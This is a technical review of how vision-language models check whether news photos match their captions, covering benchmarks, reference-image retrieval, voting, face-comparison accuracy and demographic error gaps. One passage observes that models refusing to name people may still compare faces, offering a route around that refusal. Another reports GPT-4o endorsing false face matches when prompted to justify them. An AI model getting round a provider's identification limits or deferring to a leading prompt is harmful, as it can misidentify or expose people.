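d′ = z(accuracy on real posts) + z(accuracy on fake posts)

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. This gives 1.93 for Li and colleagues' result on NewsCLIPpings and 1.35 for XFacta. With a neutral threshold, halfway between the curves, GPT-4o would score about 83% on NewsCLIPpings and 75% on XFacta. The lean therefore accounts for only about a third of the 12-point gap, and a prompt that corrected it would still leave XFacta harder.

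### Events the model already knows

Xiao and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's high scores on the older datasets to memory of the events from its training data. Their comparison can't prove this, because the datasets also differ in sources, style and how hard their fakes are to detect.

In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence because they collected claims the same way for every quarter from 2020 to early 2026. The claims come from professional fact-checkers and may include photos or videos. A model rates each one from −1 (compromised, meaning false or misleading) to 1 (intact). The measure is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the model's rating and the correct one. Always answering 0, for "not enough information", gives an error of about 1. Rating a claim 1 when the correct rating is −1, or the reverse, gives a squared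 error of 4 for that claim.

Every model did worse on claims from after its training cutoff. Without web search, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Recent claims include more videos, which are harder to check, but the error also rose on text-only claims, so memory is a likely cause of the better scores on old claims. Journalists mostly check new claims, so the error after the cutoff matters more to them.

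Models can still answer badly about old events. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Post*, tested models on 1,268 social media posts that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined in articles from 2017 to 2024. The largest category is "fauxtography", Snopes' term for misleading images. GPT-4o-mini had to label each post true, false or unproven. With the text alone, it scored 30.6% and recognised only 7.5% of the false posts. With the photo as well, it scored 34.5%, even though many of the events are old enough to be in its training data.

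The accuracies and class recalls that Xu and colleagues report imply that about 64% of the posts are false, so always answering "false" would have scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o-mini. The larger GPT-4o got 91.9% on Snopes+Reuters, another set that draws on Snopes. Model size, the extra "unproven" label and the choice of posts could all contribute to the gap, but the two studies don't separate their effects.

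Adding the photo raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3.9 points and LLaVA-1.5's by 2.2, and it slightly lowered Qwen2-VL-Chat's. Qwen's scores deserve little weight because Xu and colleagues left out answers in the wrong format, which removed about half of the model's answers.

Text can also inflate a model's score even when the model has no memory of the event. In *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali-English benchmark for out-of-context images, the text alone was often enough to tell the classes apart, largely because of how the benchmark was built. A model that does well on such data may not be using the photo. NewsCLIPpings avoids this problem because each caption appears in both classes.

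### What newer models can do

Newer models make smaller errors on recent claims. Rothermel and colleagues tested eight models without web search on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, all later than the models' training data. On the claims with images, GPT-4o's error was 1.050, slightly worse than always answering "not enough information". GPT-5.2's was 0.644, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.508 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.451. None came near 0.1, the error the researchers regard as acceptable.

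Most of the remaining error comes from rating true claims as suspect. Across all claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.049 on compromised claims but 1.210 on intact ones. Claude Opus 4.6's errors were more even, at 0.337 and 0.572. Claude had the lowest overall error but put only 62.2% of claims in the right one of three classes, against 81.1% for Gemini, because it gave cautious ratings near the middle of the scale. Such ratings keep the squared error small but often count as wrong when the researchers convert them to classes. A fact-checker might prefer Gemini for firm verdicts or Claude for avoiding confident mistakes.

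Fact-checkers rarely write about claims that turn out to be true, so Rothermel and colleagues created most of the intact claims by having language models correct false ones, while keeping the original photo or video. They checked whether the rewritten text gave the answer away and found no strong sign that it did. However, their results cover every kind of false claim, with no separate error figures for miscaptioned photos.

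*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models on images without captions. The models judge whether the situation in each image has factual support. The 1,527 test images include photographs and AI-generated pictures, and 1,150 of them show something false or misleading ("refuted"). The table gives accuracy in percent for direct answers without retrieval. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

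| Model | Supported images | Refuted images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.6 | 72.2 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.6 | 79.7 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 56.2 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | 45.7 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.7 | 96.5 | 62.6 |

Ranking the models by overall accuracy would reverse part of this order. Because three quarters of the images are refuted, Gemini 3.1 Pro would come first with about 80%, even though it rejects most of the supported images. GPT-5.5 would get 74%, just below the 75% that a model would get by always answering "refuted".

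Like GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 switches from one kind of error to the other. It rejected too many intact claims in VeriTaS, but here it accepts more than half of the refuted images. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are more balanced, with gaps of 7 and 5 points between the classes. Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model's explanation contained enough evidence for its verdict. Without retrieval, no model exceeded 9.1%.

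GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still has the best-documented results for judging whether a real photo belongs with its caption without outside evidence. The entity results come from small models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 have taken the image-only test but not a caption test, and the GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude 5 generations appear in none of these studies.

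## How are reference images found and shown to the model?

A model that doesn't recognise a person or a bridge can still compare the photo it is checking with other pictures of that person or bridge. Image search finds such pictures for most names in the news, but some of the results show someone or something else. Much of the design work goes into keeping the model from basing its answer on those wrong results.

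### Similarity scores before vision-language models

Müller-Budack, Theiner and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Analytics for Real-world News using Measures of Cross-modal Entity Consistency*, compared news photos with web images without any language model. Their system extracted the names from an article, searched for each one on Google, Bing and Wikidata (a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia), and kept up to ten images per source. Neural networks turned every picture into a list of numbers, called features. The system then compared the features a of the news photo with the features b of a reference image by their cosine similarity,

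similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is highest when the two lists have the same proportions.

For persons, the features came from FaceNet, a face recognition network. A search for a politician also returns pictures of other people, so the system grouped all the faces it found by similarity and used the average of the largest group as the reference face. For places, the features came from a network trained to estimate where a photo was taken, and for events, from a network trained to classify scenes. For both, the system compared the news photo with every reference image and kept the highest similarity, because genuine pictures of the same country or crisis can look too different for grouping to work well. An article's score for persons, places or events was the score of its best-matching name in that category, since a photo rarely shows everything the text mentions.

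The result is a score such as 0.7, with no set threshold for "yes". Müller-Budack and colleagues therefore devised a forced-choice test, which Tahmasebi and colleagues later reused. The system is correct when a photo scores higher with the article's original names than with substitutes of the same type.

| Replacement names | English articles | German articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random persons | 0.94 | 0.94 |
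| Persons of the same gender and citizenship | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Random places, outdoor photos | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Places 25 to 200 km away, outdoor photos | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Random events | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Events of the same class | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The English figures cover only the half of the articles whose original names scored highest, which favours the system. Human annotators checked that the German photos show something named in the text, but only 31 of the German articles have a visible event.

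Forced-choice accuracy isn't comparable with yes/no accuracy, because in a forced choice the system only has to rank two sets of names. If the original scores 0.52 and the substitute 0.51, the answer counts as correct, but a yes/no checker would have to accept one and reject the other. In the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, forced-choice accuracy with one original name and one substitute is Φ(d′/√2), and yes/no accuracy with a neutral threshold is Φ(d′/2). Here d′ is the distance between the average scores of originals and substitutes in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. By this estimate, a system with 94% accuracy in the forced choice would get about 86% of yes/no questions right.

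A single threshold must also work for every article, but some photos score high or low whatever names are in the text. Müller-Budack and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen original article scores higher than a randomly chosen altered one. For outdoor photos with nearby places as substitutes, this was 0.71, compared with 0.76 when the system compared two sets of names for the same photo.

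In the forced choice, Tahmasebi and colleagues found that the older method did better than vision-language models on persons but mostly worse on places and events. To illustrate single cases, they also turned the older method's similarity scores into verdicts, counting scores above 0.65 as "yes". The 2020 system had used 0.65 to group faces, after tuning on a face recognition benchmark. Tuning on faces doesn't make 0.65 a sensible threshold for places or events, whose scores come from other networks.

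### One question for each reference image

The zero-shot version keeps the image search but replaces the feature comparison with questions to the model. For each name, it works as follows:

1. Search Google, Bing and Wikidata for the name and keep up to 20 images. Tahmasebi and colleagues reused the images that the 2020 study had collected.
2. Pair each reference image with the claim photo.
3. Show the model one pair at a time, ask whether the name is consistent with the photo, and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
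4. Take the majority of the answers. If the vote is tied, choose the answer with the higher average probability.

For instance, if ten "yes" answers have an average probability of 0.9 and ten "no" answers have an average of 0.7, the tie goes to "yes".

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 accept only one image, so the researchers join the two pictures into a composite. Coloured borders separate the pictures, and the researchers ask the model how the pictures relate. The software places them side by side or one above the other, whichever comes closer to a square, because the vision encoder is designed for roughly square input. Two landscape photos in 3:2 format would go one above the other, giving 3:4 instead of 3:1. Mantis and DeepSeek-VL accept several images, so they receive the two pictures as a sequence.

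A composite gives each picture only about half of the encoder's pixels, which could matter when a face is already small. *VOILA* (2025), a test with visual analogy puzzles, compared collages with separate images on GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL. Performance was about 40% lower with collages, probably because of limited resolution. The loss was smaller for LLaVA-OneVision, which cuts a large picture into tiles and encodes each at full resolution. The loss may also be smaller in a caption check, because a composite of two has fewer pictures than the puzzles. Tahmasebi and colleagues didn't try both formats on the same model, so their results can't separate the effect of the format from differences between models.

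Asking the model about each reference image separately takes many calls. Tahmasebi and colleagues list 5,860 names for 266 English articles, or 22 per article. With 20 images per name, that makes 440 calls per article, compared with 22 without reference images. An ordinary article probably needs fewer. Müller-Budack and colleagues counted on average 4.0 persons, 4.9 places and 1.3 events in English articles that mention at least one of that type, which suggests about ten names and 200 calls. The newer list probably includes altered names too, since it has 29 persons per German article, while the 2020 study counted 5.4. The older method also needed less computation per image, because software can store a picture's features and reuse them for any number of news photos.

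### When a vote helps

Whether 20 answers are better than one depends on how many of the reference images are right. Suppose that the named person is in the claim photo, that the model says "yes" with probability 0.8 when the reference image shows that person, and that it says "yes" with probability 0.1 when the image shows someone else. If w is the share of wrong images, a single comparison gives the correct answer with probability

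p = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.1 × w

With 20% wrong images, p is 0.66, and with 60% wrong images it is 0.38. A majority of five independent comparisons is correct with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table extends this invented example to larger votes and to a person who isn't in the photo, and gives the share of correct answers. For the absent person, the model outputs "yes" for each reference image with probability 0.1.

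| Rule for answering "yes" | In the photo, 20% wrong images | In the photo, 60% wrong images | Not in the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 66% | 38% | 90% |
| Majority of 5 | 78% | 28% | 99% |
| Majority of 19 | 93% | 14% | almost 100% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 95% | 63% | 92% |

Voting helps when p is above one half, which in this example means fewer than 43% wrong images. With more wrong images than that, each additional image makes the checker more likely to miss a person who is in the photo. It also makes the checker more accurate on people who are absent, so poor retrieval could look like an improvement on a dataset where most of the named people are not visible.

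A majority rule is also strict. Requiring only two "yes" answers out of five works far better when most images are wrong, but it produces more false matches. For places and events, the 2020 system went further and based the score on the single closest match. Müller-Budack and colleagues had expected a rule that ignores the highest similarities to handle wrong images better, but using the maximum worked best. They suggest that a wrong picture of a place or event rarely resembles the news photo. The maximum did worse for people, possibly because different people's faces can look very similar.

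The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. If a little-known politician shares a name with an actor, most of the search results may show the actor. Suppose the 20% of wrong images all belong to such cases, so that one name in five has only wrong pictures and the rest have none. A single comparison is still correct 66% of the time, but a majority of five reaches only 76% and a majority of 19 only 80%, and adding more pictures would not raise accuracy above that. A blurred or turned-away face in the claim photo also causes shared errors, because it is hard to match with any reference image.

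In the 2020 study, results were sometimes slightly lower with more images per name, perhaps because search engines put the most reliable pictures first, so the extra ones are less reliable.

### Removing wrong images first

Filtering removes wrong images before the vote. In the example with 60% wrong images, a filter that removes three quarters of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones would reduce the share of wrong images to 29%. A majority of five would then be correct 67% of the time instead of 28%.

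In an early attempt to improve the order of search results with a vision-language model, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to pick the 100 images most similar to a claim, then asked InstructBLIP whether each one was relevant. They moved images that got a "yes" above those that got a "no" and kept CLIP's order within each group. The share of claims with a labelled evidence image in first place rose from 8.56% to 9.65%, but the share of labelled images in the top ten fell from 2.73% to 2.54%.

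Those low figures partly reflect missing labels, so an expert relabelled the results for ten claims. With the new labels, the first image was relevant for 80% of the claims before re-ranking and 90% after. The researchers call the improvement significant for both images and text, but for images it comes from one claim out of ten, and the precision of the top five and top ten images didn't change.

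Xiao and colleagues tested filters on images found by searching for the whole text of a post instead of a single name. Such a search often returns loosely related pictures. GPT-4o judged 81.7% of 240 posts correctly with the unfiltered images and 83.8% when images from untrustworthy websites were removed, a gain of five posts. When GPT-4o selected the relevant evidence itself, it judged 82.0% correctly but used many more tokens.

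The search made a bigger difference. With DuckDuckGo instead of Google, accuracy was 76.3%. When a language model wrote questions about suspicious details and used them to search for images, accuracy was 69.2%, lower than the 70.8% that GPT-4o reached with no evidence. This result, from their own table, contradicts Xiao and colleagues' statement that every type of evidence improved accuracy. They say the result was weak because the model's questions mostly paraphrased the caption or missed why a post was fake.

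The systems in the 2026 AVerImaTeC competition combine a fast retriever with a slower check by a vision-language model. In the baseline of Cao and colleagues, CLIP picks two candidate images for a question and Gemini 2.0 Flash chooses one. The candidates come from a collection that the organisers limited to material published before the claim. The date limit matters because a search made after a false post has spread can return the same photo with the same false caption, giving the model a reference that matches the post perfectly. The system in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* instead searches with the claim photo, using Google Lens to find pages that put it in context. This can reveal where the photo came from, but it doesn't supply independent pictures of a named person.

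Replacing CLIP with a newer retriever has had little effect so far. In *REVEAL*, Tariq and Kementchedjhieva (2026) switched to SigLIP2, a similar model, and their evidence score went from 0.244 to 0.245. A likely reason is that only 1.6% of the human annotators' answers in this dataset are images, so better image search can raise the score only slightly. The full system still mistook generic mountain roads for a named highway in Jammu and wrongly accepted the claim.

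*Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) retrieves images with ColPali, which stores separate features for each patch of an image and can match part of a query to part of a picture. One search uses only the claim photo, and another uses the photo, the claim text and a generated question. Each search returns three images. A vision-language model then looks at each image in a separate call and either uses it to answer the question or discards it as irrelevant.

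The researchers measured what each part contributes by testing a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 152 claims. The score is the share of claims with a correct verdict and enough evidence. The last column gives the average time per claim.

| Version | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.336 | 475 |
| Irrelevant images kept | 0.314 | 562 |
| No search by photo alone | 0.325 | 266 |
| No search by photo and text together | 0.118 | 291 |
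| One image per search instead of three | 0.351 | 199 |
| Images shrunk to one eighth | 0.331 | 76 |

Discarding irrelevant images improved the result by about three claims, and using one image per search did no worse than using three. Removing the search that used both the text and the photo caused the large loss. Upravitelev and colleagues conclude that shrinking the images keeps performance comparable, and the score in the table supports that, but the share of correct verdicts regardless of evidence fell from 71.1% to 64.5%.

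### Sending all the images at once

A model that accepts many images makes the composite unnecessary and could replace the vote too. One prompt could hold the claim photo and all 20 reference images for a name, so an article with ten names would need ten calls instead of 200. The model could also exclude reference images that show a different person, which a vote over separate pairs can't do.

*More Images, More Problems?* (Das, Bulat and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models from 2024, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, were poor at counting objects across a set of pictures. Accuracy fell steadily as the sets grew from 2 to 35 images, and it dropped sharply when the objects were spread over several pictures instead of one. The main cause was the length of the input. Merging neighbouring image tokens to make the input four to eight times shorter raised accuracy, but blurring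 the pictures without changing the length did not. LLaVA-OneVision did best when the whole set took up about as many tokens as one or two images normally do.

Training on multi-image tasks can help. In *Weaving Context Across Images* (2025), a version of LLaVA-OneVision fine-tuned this way kept its advantage over the original model with 11 to 14 images and got slightly worse with more than 15.

Larger commercial models also had trouble when several pictures were relevant. *RealBench* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a sentence from a Chinese social media post and asked which of the post's images it belonged to. GPT-4o was right 65.3% of the time when one image matched but 28.6% when several did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 78.6% to 39.3%. Checking a name is easier in one respect, because the model needs only a few good matches rather than every matching picture.

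These models are one to two years old, and newer ones may handle 20 images without difficulty. With an older or smaller model, it seems safer to filter the search results to a few images and shrink them before putting them in one prompt. A single prompt leaves no record of which reference images matched, so a developer who wants a person to review the verdict should have the model list the matches.

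## Do reference images help the model recognise persons?

In every comparison by Tahmasebi and colleagues, reference images raised accuracy on persons, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy on places and events did not rise consistently.

| Model | English articles, without | English articles, with | German articles, without | German articles, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
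| DeepSeek-VL | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Without accuracy for each class, it is again unclear whether the models recognised more of the visible people or gave fewer false "yes" answers about absent ones. If the figures cover all the listed names, even Mantis's accuracy of 0.84 is below the 0.96 that always answering "no" would achieve.

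Some of the gain could also come from the majority vote over up to 20 answers. Running the same vote with 20 pictures of somebody else would show how much the right face contributes.

### From recalling a face to comparing two

Without a reference image, a model can confirm that a photo shows a certain minister only if it learned in training what the minister looks like. The web has thousands of captioned photos of a president but few of a regional politician. A reference image puts the face into the prompt, so the model only has to judge whether two pictures show the same person. In principle this works for anyone with a picture online, including people who became known after the model's training ended.

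Models compare familiar faces better than unfamiliar ones. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models one face and asked which of four others belonged to the same person, so guessing would score 25%. The familiar faces were East Asian male celebrities whom the model could recognise, and the unfamiliar ones were synthetic faces from the same demographic group. An image generator made new pictures of both in different poses and lighting. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 83.9% of the time for celebrities and 65.7% for unfamiliar faces. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B scored 77.1% and 41.1%, and Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 50.4% and 36.5%.

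Shahgir and colleagues argue that the model matches familiar faces by converting each one to a name and comparing the names. For unfamiliar faces it has no names to compare, so it relies on vague or invented descriptions. If so, reference images help least with unfamiliar people, even though a checker needs them most for those people.

Their face results support this explanation better for the small model than for the large one. The researchers also compared the models' internal features for the faces, without asking for an answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing features identified the right celebrity 92.8% of the time and the right unfamiliar face 74.1% of the time. The gap was just as large in the model's answers, so it lost about as much accuracy on celebrities as on strangers when it had to answer. Either the celebrities' faces are easier to tell apart, or the features already contain some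 knowledge of who they are. In the 2B model, accuracy fell by 20 points on celebrities and 30 on strangers when it had to answer.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't make up for the missing name. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on unfamiliar faces from 65.7% to 63.8%.

### General models against face recognition networks

Dedicated face recognition networks are better at comparing faces than vision-language models. In the forced-choice test, the network in the 2020 system scored 0.91 to 0.95 on persons, while InstructBLIP and LLaVA scored 0.78 to 0.91.

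Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, measured the gap directly. They gave 27 open models pairs of cropped faces and asked, "Are these two images of the same person?" Each of the six tests has 6,000 pairs, half of them showing the same person. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models and a dedicated network.

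| Pairs of photos | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-38B | Dedicated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photos (LFW) | 93.3 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 99.8 |
| Two frontal views (CFP-FF) | 93.1 | 89.5 | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| Frontal view and profile (CFP-FP) | 86.9 | 79.1 | 72.5 | 98.3 |
| Different poses (CPLFW) | 75.3 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 92.1 |
| Different ages (CALFW) | 72.0 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 95.5 |
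| 30-year age gap (AgeDB-30) | 66.0 | 59.1 | 55.7 | 98.3 |
| Average | 81.1 | 76.6 | 72.6 | 97.3 |

Qwen2-VL-7B had the best average of the 27 models, and nine averaged within one point of 50%. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel write that larger models do better until the gains level off, but in their table the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averages 70.3%, six points below the 7-billion-parameter version.

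The drop with age matters here because out-of-context images are often old. A post may present a picture from the 1990s as new, while an image search for the person's name returns mostly recent portraits. With a 30-year gap, Qwen2-VL-7B was right on only two pairs in three. Adding portraits from the same period won't fix this, since they have the same age gap. Pictures from several decades should work better, provided that the checker accepts a few good matches without requiring a majority.

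Pose causes similar problems, since people in news photos often look away from the camera. Some photos show no face to compare, such as the one of the hooded prisoner that social media users took for Nicolás Maduro.

### What LLaVA may be matching

Reference images raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the English news articles by 17 points, which is puzzling given its results on the six face tests. The 7-billion-parameter version scored exactly 50.0% on every test, as a model would if it always gave the same answer, and the 13-billion version did no better.

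The composite images and the yes/no scoring in the news test may explain part of this. That test also used whole photos, which contain more clues than a cropped face.

Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, found that including hair, shoulders and background helped LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder match photos of the same person. They compared the encoder's features directly, without using the language model, and set the threshold so that only one in 10,000 pairs of different people counted as a match. The features matched 63% of same-person pairs with tightly cropped faces and 71% with the wider crops. ArcFace, a dedicated face recognition network, fell from 99% to 33% with the wider crops because it was trained on tight ones.

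LLaVA's encoder therefore captures a good deal about a person's identity that the model doesn't use in its written answers. It also draws on the surroundings of the face. In a news check, this could help if the image search returns other pictures from the same occasion, but it could also produce a false match between two people who wear the same uniform or stand at the same lectern.

### Commercial models on hard pairs

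The Idiap researchers couldn't test commercial models because of the datasets' licences. Sony and colleagues tested GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4 on 4,000 difficult image pairs from the IJB-S dataset, half showing the same person and half different people. GPT-4o recognised 80.7% of the same-person pairs and rejected 68.3% of the different-person pairs. Grok-4 recognised 91.3% but rejected only 25.9%, so it mistook about three in four pairs of different people for the same person.

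The paper's text gives GPT-4o's overall accuracy as 78.8%, while the table gives 74.5%. The difference comes from 221 pairs that GPT-4o declined to judge, which the table counts as errors and the text leaves out.

Both models beat AdaFace, a dedicated network that scored 42.0%, but the comparison is unfair because Sony and colleagues chose the pairs that AdaFace had found hardest. AdaFace got every different-person pair wrong. On a broader set of 24,489 pairs, combining AdaFace's scores with those of GPT-4o or Grok-4 brought no improvement.

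Hard pairs are still relevant, because a mistaken or dishonest caption often involves someone who looks like the person named. Suppose that a caption is equally likely to name the right person or a lookalike of this kind. After a "yes" from Grok-4, the probability that the name is right is

0.913 / (0.913 + 0.741) = 55%

which is hardly better than before. After a "yes" from GPT-4o it is at least 72%.

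The question's wording can also create false matches. In another test, Sony and colleagues used 50 pairs of different people that AdaFace had wrongly matched. When the prompt said that AdaFace had matched the faces and asked GPT-4o to explain why they belonged to the same person, GPT-4o rejected the match for only 6 of the 50 pairs. When the prompt just asked whether both images showed the same person, GPT-4o got all 50 right. Some of the pairs, such as a man and a woman, were easy for a human to tell apart. A caption also tells the model who is supposed to be in the photo, so it seems safer to leave it out of the prompt when asking the model to compare faces.

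Reference images may be unreliable if someone has altered them. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) tested pictures in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok had filled in the hidden part of a face. These pictures resembled the real person much less than another genuine photo of that person would. An "unmasked" picture of a suspect is therefore a poor reference image, even if it appears under the right name.

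### Differences by ethnicity and gender

General models make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested eight vision-language models on the Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) dataset. Qwen2-VL-7B judged 76.7% of pairs correctly for Caucasian faces, 68.4% for Indian, 65.6% for Asian and 60.4% for African faces. These are the dataset's own group names. All eight models did best on Caucasian faces, and seven did worst on African faces. The dedicated network scored between 97.7% and 99.3% on every group.

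In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked many of the same models for a similarity score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. They report the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs. All eight models with usable scores again had their highest error on African faces. Qwen2-VL-7B's error was 39.6% for African faces, 34.6% for Caucasian, 34.1% for Indian and 24.4% for Asian.

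The two studies use the same dataset but disagree about which group does best. An error of 24.4% corresponds to an accuracy of 75.6%, close to the 2025 figure for Caucasian faces, and an error of 34.6% corresponds to 65.4%, close to the 2025 figure for Asian faces. Several other models show the same pattern, so the Caucasian and Asian labels may be swapped in one of the papers. A swap would not affect the result for African faces.

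The order changes on a second dataset, IJB-C, where Caucasian faces had the highest error for five of the eight models, including Qwen2-VL-7B with 9.1%, against 6.3% for African faces. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the much lower overall errors on IJB-C to its larger number of pictures per person, about 20 on average compared with fewer than four in RFW, because the method averages the scores over all of them. This suggests that several reference images would help a caption checker too, but the checker has only one claim photo, and the two datasets differ in other ways.

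Differences between men and women were smaller. On IJB-C, seven of the eight models had a higher error for women, but the gap was at most 3.8 percentage points. Qwen2-VL-7B's error was 8.3% for women and 8.2% for men. The study covers only open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

These differences matter more when a checker applies one threshold to everybody. At its equal-error threshold on RFW, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly matched about 61% of different-person pairs in the worst group and 21% in the best, as calculated from the reported gap and ratio between groups.

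A false match in a caption check harms the person the caption names. If a post says a local politician took part in a riot, and the checker matches the politician's portrait to a stranger in the crowd, it appears to confirm the accusation and also misidentifies the stranger. A missed match casts doubt on a genuine photo and helps the person in it deny having been there.

### Models that refuse to identify people

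Some assistants won't say who is in a photo, even if they could recognise the person. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, Claude refuses to name people in images. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had steered GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people, including celebrities and politicians.

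Other companies have been less strict. In July 2025, the blogger minimaxir (2025) asked six models to name the people in a photo of Barack Obama. GPT-4.1 declined and Claude Sonnet 4 described the scene without naming him, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL all named him. A model that names people can still get them wrong, as when Mistral's model mistook Priscilla Chan for Sheryl Sandberg in a photo of Chan and Mark Zuckerberg.

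*MultiPriv* (2025), a test of how models handle private information, found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused at high rates when asked to re-identify a person. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at intermediate rates. The OpenAI and Google results predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

Models seem to refuse less often when asked to compare two faces than when asked to name one. GPT-4o declined only 5.5% of the hard pairs from Sony and colleagues, and Grok-4 declined none. Reference images could therefore make it possible to check who is in a photo with a model that refuses to answer from memory. Anthropic's guide mentions naming people but not comparing them. However, matching a face to a labelled portrait is still identifying someone, and a provider's rules may cover that. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in 2024 that an earlier version of Microsoft's terms for its Azure OpenAI service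 prohibited both identifying people from their faces and verifying who they are.

A checker also needs a rule for refusals. If it counts them as "no", it will flag genuine photos of people just because the model refused to answer. The yes/no formula hides refusals altogether. It is better to record a refusal as "not checked" and show the claim photo and the reference images to a person, who can compare the faces.

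## Why do reference images help less with places and events?

Reference images lowered accuracy on places in seven of the eight comparisons by Tahmasebi and colleagues and left it unchanged in the eighth. On events, they helped a lot with the German articles and very little with the English ones. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy without reference images and the second is the accuracy with them:

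| Model | Places, English | Places, German | Events, English | Events, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.75 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.57 → 0.85 |
| Mantis | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.79 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.61 → 0.80 |

### A city has no single look

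Two photos of the same city may have nothing in common, whereas photos of the same person usually show the same face. If the news photo shows a tram stop in Hannover and the reference image shows the town hall, the model may answer "no" even though both are in Hannover. Image search can also return pictures of the wrong thing. Hannover shares its name with a city in the United States, and Tahmasebi and colleagues found that a Google search for "Liverpool" returned pictures of the football club. If most of the 20 pictures show the wrong thing, the majority vote will almost certainly be wrong.

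This is the researchers' explanation for the drop in accuracy, but it works only if many of the places they scored are visible in the photos. If they scored all 2,419 places listed for the English articles, only 5% were visible, so wrong "no" answers about visible places could lower accuracy by at most 5 points. DeepSeek-VL's accuracy fell by 17 points, so in that case most of its new errors would be wrong "yes" answers, perhaps because many European shopping streets look alike.

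A landmark is easier, because one good picture can represent it. Müller-Budack and colleagues broke down the results of their 2020 system by type of place. The figures show how often a random original article scored higher than a random altered one, so guessing gives 0.50:

| Type of place | Random false places | False places 25 to 200 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Tourist attraction | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Mountain | 0.96 | 0.80 |
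| City | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Street | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Country | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Ocean | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The results for oceans show that an easy test can be misleading. A random substitute for an ocean may be a town, which looks nothing like open water. When the substitute had to be a similar kind of place, the system did no better than guessing. Some rows are based on few articles (29 for mountains and 49 for oceans), but the difference between attractions and countries is what one would expect from the pictures.

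Indoor photos are even harder. When the false places were chosen at random, the 2020 system chose the original names for 74% of indoor photos and 87% of outdoor ones. A conference room in Brussels looks much like one in Ottawa. Indoor photos are also common in the news, and the system's own scene classifier labeled 58% of the English-language photos in this test as indoor.

A developer could therefore use reference images only for places with a fixed appearance, such as buildings, bridges and monuments, and identify them with Wikidata, which records what type of place a name refers to. For cities and countries, Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest finding more representative photos or building a collection of key locations, but they haven't tested either idea.

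### How far away is the false place?

The forced-choice test, which sets an article's original places against false ones, gives a more favourable picture of the models. The first figure in each cell is for 100 English articles and the second for 67 German ones:

| False places | 2020 system | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| 25 to 200 km away | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
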